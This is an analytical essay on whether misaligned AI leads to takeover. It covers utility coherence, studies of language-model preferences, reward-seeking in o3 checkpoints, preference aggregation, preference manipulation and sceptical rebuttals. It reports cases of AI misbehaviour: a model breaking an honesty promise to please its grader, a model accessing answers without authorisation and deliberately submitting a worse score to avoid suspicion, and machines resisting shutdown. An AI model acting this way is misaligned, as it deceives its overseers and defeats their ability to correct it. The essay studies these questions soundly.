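The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion tells us too little even if it is true. As Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows, we can describe any system as maximising expected utility if we know what it would do in every situation. We give it the function

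U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

and whatever it does gets the highest possible score. A robot that only spins in circles maximises a function that gives 1 for each spin. Even the tea drinker does well by a function that values making exactly those trades, in which case the £30 was money well spent.

We can't predict anything about a system from calling it a utility maximiser unless we also say what its utility depends on. The takeover argument works only if that utility depends on outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in the world, because a system whose utility doesn't depend on the future gains nothing by controlling it.

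Shah argued only against inferring goals from intelligence, and left open that people might deliberately build systems with goals. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the coherence arguments still imply a pressure on systems to consistently make certain outcomes more likely, even if they don't prove that every intelligent system will do so.

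Training gives us a more concrete and good reason to expect systems trained on long tasks to steer towards results. If developers grade a programming agent on whether the finished program works, an agent that keeps undoing its own changes will score badly, and training will make such loops rarer. But this argument is about what developers reward, so we have to look at the systems they produce to see whether they behave this way.

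### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Large language models learn by predicting text, and developers then train them further to act as assistants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether such models have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which one they would prefer.

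If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

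P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Developers probably did not intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models' answers were also less favorable to future changes in their preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present models resist such changes.

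The link to behaviour was weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. To test whether the preferences extend to new cases, they took 100 of the earlier outcomes and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent preferences should choose version 5 over a given statement at least as often as it chooses version 4 over that statement.

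When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared the versions with outside statements, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose without a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share, at 80.1%.

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no steady improvement with size. Reasoning before answering helped more:

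| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Curves without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict because a curve has six steps and fails if any one of them dips. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only 0.92⁶ ≈ 61% of curves would pass. The average result is therefore roughly what we would expect from a model that gets one step in twelve wrong. Such a model has fairly orderly preferences, but a trader could exploit even one mistake that the model makes reliably.

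### Do models act on their preferences?

A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which ones were tied to high-ranked outcomes.

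Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. The promised outcomes did have some effect. If winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no outcome attached.

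So the models could write better and could respond to consequences, but their own rankings did not motivate them to try harder. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would play harder if winning meant more chess. A model's preferences might still affect which tasks it accepts or what advice it gives. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work that found such effects on refusals and on advice about donations.

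### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A system that pursues the wrong objective should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a delivery robot is meant to stop at a line. If it always stops 3 metres past the line, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. A second robot stops 3 metres short on half its attempts and 3 metres past on the other half. Its average position is on the line, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

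The researchers tested models on science and general knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and software repairs, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from inconsistency. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions cannot be the whole explanation.

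Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions errors tended to become less consistent with size, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Critics think this conclusion goes too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper switches between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherence". One of the paper's researchers agreed in reply that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the same results could have causes unrelated to the models.

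The measure is also easy to misread because it is a share of total error, so it can rise even when both kinds of error shrink. If a better model cuts its squared bias from 70 to 4 and its variance from 30 to 6, the inconsistent share of its error doubles from 30% to 60%. Inconsistent errors also don't show that a system lacks a goal, since a chess player can lose ten games in ten different ways while trying to win all of them.

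Another limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training objective probably matched what people wanted in the study's tasks. They worry that where the two don't match, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. Russell and Bostrom had this kind of mismatch in mind. The study does make the long secret plan in Bostrom's story less likely for systems of this kind, because such a plan requires many consistent steps in a row.

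### Reward and what a system learns from it

Researchers have produced real cases similar to the imaginary robot that learned to seek green doors. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a simple video game for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand end anyway, still avoiding obstacles on the way. The argument for takeover depends on AI systems combining intact skill with the wrong goal, as this agent did on a very small scale.

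The agent didn't learn to seek reward either, since it ran past the thing that would have earned it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this should not surprise us. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward.

Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the press, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thinking about the button has never led to a press, so training has not given the robot an interest in the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects rubbish.

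Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favor systems that want reward over systems that want something that goes along with reward, as green doors did for the delivery robot.

Turner limits this argument to certain training methods and had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that many learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner also concedes that varied training might favour thoughts about reward, because these help with every task, while a habit such as reaching for rubbish helps with only one.

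Training on varied tasks could favour a general habit of working out what earns reward over habits specific to one task. If a training run has 10,000 rounds and all of them involve rubbish, training can strengthen the habit of reaching for rubbish 10,000 times, and the general habit just as often. If the rounds are split equally among 100 different tasks, training can strengthen each task's own habits only 100 times, but it can still strengthen the general habit 10,000 times.

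### Measuring reward-seeking

It is hard to test whether a model seeks reward, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task at all costs.

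The researchers used documents to convey these preferences because a model might disbelieve a prompt that stated them, or recognise it as a test. They described two authorities with conflicting preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that its developers wanted the same thing. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority.

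The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. Each version had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
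|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. A growing tendency to follow documents does not fully explain the change. In a separate set of coding tests, models increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, but their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

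This is the best evidence so far that training by reward can produce a system that pursues the reward process itself. Turner's argument still explains why this need not happen, but it no longer justifies a general expectation that it won't. However, OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result.

The experiment also does not show that o3 had a single stable objective. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model may, for example, think about graders while coding but not in ordinary conversation. They cannot tell whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that seeks approval only when it expects grading has no obvious goal when it expects none, and we cannot safely predict from its test results what it will do then.

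### Understanding and caring

The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that breaking the promise went against what its developers intended, and broke it anyway. This is relevant to a dispute about the genie that takes wishes literally, the oldest image in the alignment literature. Mazeika and colleagues recall a modern version in which a household robot, told to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat.

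Any good language model can identify this as something people don't want. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this ability weakens part of the case made by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Its writers had stressed how hard it would be to give a machine a reliable way of telling good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people, so programmers would not have to write human values out in code.

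MIRI's writers replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand people, and had feared that it wouldn't care. Earlier writing supports them. In 2013 MIRI's Rob Bensinger published an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence*, where a machine told to make people happy may understand that they did not mean electrodes in their brains, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant.

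But Barnett argued that people could use a model's understanding to specify an objective, not that MIRI had expected stupid machines. Being able to do so is a real gain. Asking a language model to check the delivery robot's utility function would probably reveal that it left out the flowers. Developers can also have one model grade another's behaviour, which makes it easier to reward the right things.

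That helps with outer alignment, but not necessarily with inner alignment. A system trained by a wise grader may learn to do what is right, or it may learn to do what the grader will approve. The better the grader's judgement, the less often these differ, but the o3 results suggest that the second possibility can happen in practice.

Højmark and colleagues cite another case, from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model put its understanding to bad use. It gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

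This is what MIRI's reply would lead us to expect. The model understood people well enough to predict what would make them suspicious, and used this to avoid getting caught. Its behavior is weaker evidence that it had a stable objective of its own, since it may only have been trying to get a good result on the task it was given.

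## Are human preferences a workable target?

A machine with one stable objective still needs the right one. Most alignment researchers assume that the right one is to satisfy human preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find four assumptions in this work:

1. People choose roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
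2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, for machines as well as people.
3. A machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. A machine that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Most approaches to alignment rely on at least two of these.

The first assumption underlies much of modern economics, and it lets a machine learn what people want by watching what they do. A utility function also sums up countless comparisons in a compact form and gives guidance in situations nobody has met before. Engineers usually allow for mistakes by adding noise, so that the probability of a choice *c* is

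P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the best option. But people also make mistakes that are not random. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, for example, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

Thornley showed that an agent can avoid being money-pumped without ranking every pair of options, which undercuts the usual argument for the second assumption. People often can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function assigns a number to each life, so a machine that used such a function might steer the person towards one life before they had made up their mind. Expected utility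 theory also explains only how to pursue preferences, not which ones are worth pursuing, so even a sadist can follow it perfectly.

### What a choice reveals

The third assumption is attractive because a machine that gives people what they prefer doesn't have to judge how they should live. But it has to find out what they prefer, and Russell wants their behaviour to be its ultimate source of information about this.

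Suppose a machine watches Anna choose lunch in a canteen that serves burgers and salads. She buys a burger nine days out of ten. If she follows the formula above with β = 1, a burger must be worth 2.2 more to her than a salad, because e²·² is about 9. Other accounts of Anna fit the same behaviour:

| Account of Anna | Burger's value to her minus salad's | How she chooses | Chance of a burger |
|---|---|---|---|
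| Roughly rational | +2.2 | She follows her preferences, with some noise | 90% |
| Tempted | −0.8 | The smell of the grill adds 3 to the burger's pull | 90% |
| Perverse | −2.2 | She tends to take what she likes less (β = −1) | 90% |
| Indifferent | 0 | She follows a habit | 90% |

A helpful machine would bring her burgers on the first account and salads on the second and third. On the fourth, it wouldn't matter.

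*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. The paper uses "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's preferences into actions, including the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from those preferences. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict everything they will do. If Anna buys salad whenever the grill is broken, she may have escaped temptation, or she may enjoy burgers more when she can smell them. Asking her helps only if the machine already has some idea of when to believe her.

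When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. Turning the rational Anna into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, so the two accounts are almost equally simple. Some of the simplest accounts are useless, such as one in which Anna wants nothing and just does what she does. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

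The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because people work out what others want all the time and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that machines will need some too. One such assumption is enough to rule out the perverse Anna. Deciding between the rational Anna and the tempted one is harder, because it depends on which of her desires should count.

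Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. If Anna picks salad whenever she orders a day ahead, the machine would infer that she prefers salad. That seems reasonable for meals and medicines, but someone who values spontaneity could object.

### Three flatmates and a robot

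The fourth assumption raises a different problem, which remains even if the machine knows exactly what each person wants. Suppose three flatmates share a robot that has time for one job on Saturday. The numbers show how much each of them values each job:

| | Cooking | Cleaning | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Leo | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 6 |

If they vote on two options at a time, Maya and Leo choose cooking over cleaning, Maya and Sam choose cleaning over gardening, and Sam and Leo choose gardening over cooking. Each flatmate has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

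The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are
- put one option above another if everybody does
- compare two options using only people's rankings of those two
- avoid making one person a dictator.

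Livson and Prokopenko (2025) strengthen the result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They show that satisfying all of Arrow's conditions except consistency leads to a cycle through every option, which leaves the group with no overall ranking.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out good group decisions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explains that the difficulty can disappear if people's preferences have a suitable structure. Suppose the flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Then 20 degrees wins a majority vote against any other setting.

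The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Eckersley points out that AI systems may not be limited to rankings, since they might learn how strongly people prefer something. In the flatmates' case, adding up the numbers makes cooking the clear winner.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding them up. Suppose that each person and the machine satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that they agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

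U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't give the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, reasoning that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being each person. But equal weights mean little without a common scale. If we multiply all of Sam's numbers by ten, Sam will make the same choices as before. Yet the totals become 13 for cooking, 32 for cleaning and 24 for gardening, so the robot cleans. Somebody has to decide how Sam's 3 compares with Maya's 10, and their choices alone cannot settle it. Harsanyi's premises also exclude anyone who cannot rank all their options.

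### How developers already combine preferences

Developers of language models combine preferences whether they mean to or not. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method treats disagreement as random error about a single correct answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a reward model on human comparisons resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the reward model, the method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

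Borda's rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. Now we add a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y, which everybody ranks just below Y. X still beats each rival 60% of the time, so its score stays at 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, so its score rises to (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models produce paraphrases constantly, so this could easily happen in practice.

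Many developers replace the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In this example that would restore X, but it treats a 51–49 split as unanimous. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models often mispredict what minorities prefer even when they predict the majority's preferences well. It accepts that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to this kind of training, but argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. The flatmates' case supports this, since the choice of scale alone changed the robot's job.

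### Accepting uncertainty

Eckersley worries more about cases where there may be no satisfactory trade-off. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of possible populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. One is that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. His proof shows that principles most people accept together produce a circular ranking, as the flatmates' votes do. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting principles.

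Eckersley proposes that machines should be uncertain about such comparisons. Suppose there are three principles: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any single ranking must break at least one of them. If a machine assigns probabilities to several rankings, its probabilities of breaking each principle must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. With a circle of *n* principles, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken, so a machine can't consistently be more than 1 − 1/*n* confident in every principle.

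A machine could act only when one option is clearly more likely than the others to be best, and ask for supervision otherwise. This is sensible for rare and important decisions, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. A hospital system that can't choose which of two patients should get the last bed may refer the choice to a doctor who can't decide either, and leaving the bed empty is worse than giving it to either patient.

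### When the machine changes what people want

So far, the flatmates and Anna have had fixed preferences, but people's preferences change, and a machine may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

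The assistant might also have learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She would end up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

A second example shows why a machine might do this deliberately. Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each new one is worth +100. Let leaving Bob alone be worth 0. If the machine scores each round by what Bob wants at the time, showing him theories for ten rounds earns

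−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

so it converts him. This pays whenever there are more than two rounds.

Scoring every round by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but it would also keep supplying conspiracy theories to anyone who began as a conspiracy theorist, even after they lost interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that encourages a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because he approved of them when it learned his preferences.

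"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Numerical scores for a person's preferences before and after a machine influences them can't settle whether the influence is acceptable, because the same scores can describe very different cases. They could describe a machine that draws someone into conspiracy theories, or one that gives a child piano lessons the child hates at first and later loves. Many people would want the machine to go ahead with the piano lessons.

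*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about people whose moral judgements change over time. A machine should probably follow the later judgement if the person has thought the matter through, but it may have reason to ignore other changes. To tell these cases apart, it needs information about why the judgement changed.

Treating preferences as fixed also has drawbacks for whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems with fixed targets could tie people to values that are becoming obsolete. This is a milder version of the worry about an AI that still enforces the values of 1800.

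### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that it is a mistake to look for preferences that exist independently of the machine. People have immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are and more abstract values, and these often conflict. Even asking about preferences can alter them. In a classic experiment, people looked more favourably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were identical. Technology can have similar effects on a large scale. When Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, the emotions they expressed changed.

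Kanwal and Tran therefore want to limit how a machine may change people, rather than forbid all change. They criticise one of Carroll and colleagues' more cautious rules, which lets a machine act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a machine that followed it would often do nothing.

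Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, and how much the person regrets the outcome when looking back. The limit on regret would not help Bob, who is delighted to have become a conspiracy theorist. They also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, which would help him, but somebody has to define manipulation and decide how much is too much. Their proposal describes the problem better than a search for the "true" preferences does, but it still depends on judgements that preferences cannot supply.

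### Six other targets

If preferences aren't a good target, something else has to replace them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possibilities, including two kinds of preference:

| Target | What the machine does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me literally, as when King Midas's food turned to gold |
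| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may mean to do something foolish or cruel |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may be addicted, want to control others, or have learned to expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively good for me | Stealing may be good for me, and my interests may conflict with yours |
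| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Gabriel prefers values as the target because they can combine the others. For instance, a machine might follow a user's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody else. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than expecting anyone to prove which moral theory is true.

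In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the machine should do what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. This resembles the informed preferences target, but it covers everyone rather than one person. Unlike a target based on present opinion, it would let a machine correct moral errors that nearly everyone now makes.

However, nobody knows how to calculate what humanity would endorse, and there may not be a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If the order matters, somebody has to choose an order for the machine's imagined process of reflection, and different choices could lead to different futures.

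### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than pursue one target set for all machines. They think the people a system affects should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm other people. It would treat preferences as evidence about what a good assistant would do, rather than maximise them.

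Developers already do something like this when they ask people to compare a model's answers. They usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which the person would most enjoy. The difference can be important. Most users might enjoy a model that wrote copyrighted stories for them, but if the norm gives copyright holders a veto, the number of users who want such stories doesn't matter.

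This approach is less demanding because a machine can learn a limited set of rules more easily than everybody's preferences about everything, and people who disagree about the best world may still agree that cars should stop at red lights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that no company or government that could realistically build a machine to serve humanity's combined preferences would have an incentive to do so.

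People may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that machines could follow norms that people would agree on if they negotiated, and that people can use separate machines where their choices barely affect others. But a machine that predicts a hypothetical agreement has to work out what people want, which brings back the problem with Anna. Real negotiations are easier to observe, though their results depend partly on who can walk away without losing much. Role-based norms are more convincing for familiar jobs such as driving than for a machine whose abilities have no precedent.

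### Takeover or unfairness?

Most objections to combining preferences concern fairness. Majority voting, Borda's rule and Harsanyi's sum can give different answers about what a robot should do, but if everybody prefers survival to extinction, all three rank survival above extinction. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, finding the best values for a whole society. Arrow's theorem is mainly an obstacle to the maximalist aim.

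The inference problem matters to takeover if it affects whether people can correct the machine. A machine that misjudges Anna's taste in lunch does little harm as long as she can tell it to stop. But if it can treat her choice of burgers as a lapse, it can also treat her order to stop as a lapse, like the faulty robot in Carey's game.

Machines that change preferences pose a more direct threat. An off switch protects people only while they want to use it. The machine that converts Bob doesn't have to resist him, because he stops objecting. A system that did this to millions of people could take away their control while keeping them satisfied throughout.

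Excessive certainty may also be dangerous. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved either conjecture. The off-switch game gives some support to the second, but the second conjecture's exception is large, because people who can build a rival machine might well count as such a threat.

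A machine that served somebody's preferences tolerably well and accepted correction might therefore avoid catastrophe without being just. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) use the term "social value misalignment" for systems that fail to meet standards such as fairness. Their examples include facial analysis and medical software that worked less well for women and for people who were not white. Only the organisations that ran this software, not the people it failed, could have switched it off at any time.

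## Does a wrong objective lead to takeover?

A machine could have a stable but wrong objective without ever trying to take power. The argument that misalignment leads to takeover also requires that the machine have a reason to seize control and the means to succeed. Several well-known scientists think the argument fails at this step.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that fears of machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Humans want to dominate rivals and accumulate resources because their brains were shaped by natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers has no such history, so it can be highly intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

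Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, likewise thinks machines will lack self-preservation and jealousy unless people build them in. As Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

Pinker's argument is a good reply to Čapek, whose robots rebel out of human pride, but a strange one to Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis is almost the same as Pinker's premise. Both accept that a clever machine need not seek power for its own sake, but they disagree about whether it would seek power as a means to something else.

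Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies to both sceptics that it doesn't matter whether we build in a desire to survive, since the machine will acquire one as a subgoal of any objective we do build in. He gives a similar answer to people who say we can always switch the machine off. A superintelligent machine will have thought of that, he argues, so we can no more "just switch it off" than beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

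Russell is right that a machine can resist shutdown without an instinct for survival, but "any objective" is too strong, since ordinary chess programs don't model their own off switch. His comparison with AlphaGo also assumes, without showing it, that the machine would be as far ahead of us at preventing shutdown as AlphaGo is at Go. AlphaGo's skill at Go doesn't stop anyone standing next to the computer from unplugging it.

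### Clever machines and foolish mistakes

Pinker also thinks that the scenarios in the alignment literature are self-contradictory. One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that a global version of this would require people gifted enough to design an almost all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that could rewire brains but would misunderstand a simple request. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence.

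The complaint about misunderstanding fails because, as MIRI's writers argued, a machine may understand what people want and not care. Russell gives the same answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that no program could be smart enough to subvert society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing.

Pinker's objection about testing is much better. He points out that deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95% since the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accidents. He finds it hard to believe that engineers would forget these lessons and suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

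Russell replies that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason to stop. He adds that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the warnings to stop. But engineers studied both accidents and changed how they run reactors, which is the process Pinker describes. That process would fail only if the first serious accident left people unable to make such changes.

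As part of his case, Pinker wrote that AI systems could not manage stepwise or abstract reasoning, and that none had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The first claim is out of date, and events in the summer of 2026 make the second hard to defend now.

### Power that people hand over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says one of their diagrams captures the central disagreement. It shows two routes from capability to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think capability turns into power only when institutions let it. They reject the view that a more capable system is more or less automatically a more powerful one, so that people's safety depends on whether they can control what it does with that power.

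Narayanan and Kapoor want safety work to concentrate on what AI systems are allowed to do, using audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and ordinary regulation. A hospital, for example, could own the best diagnostic system in the world and still not allow it to prescribe drugs. They also expect a system that takes instructions too literally, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, to fail at small jobs long before anyone gives it a big one.

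Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, don't claim to be certain. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend resilience, which means building a society that can absorb harm and recover. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan says he thinks even self-improving AI would be a normal technology.

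This is a strong objection to Turing's argument, which went straight from machines outthinking people to machines controlling them. It is weaker against Cade's account, in which governments hand power to machines because their rivals do. A regulator can restrict a hospital's software without much fear of losing a war, but military leaders may fear that restricting their own machines would help a rival win one.

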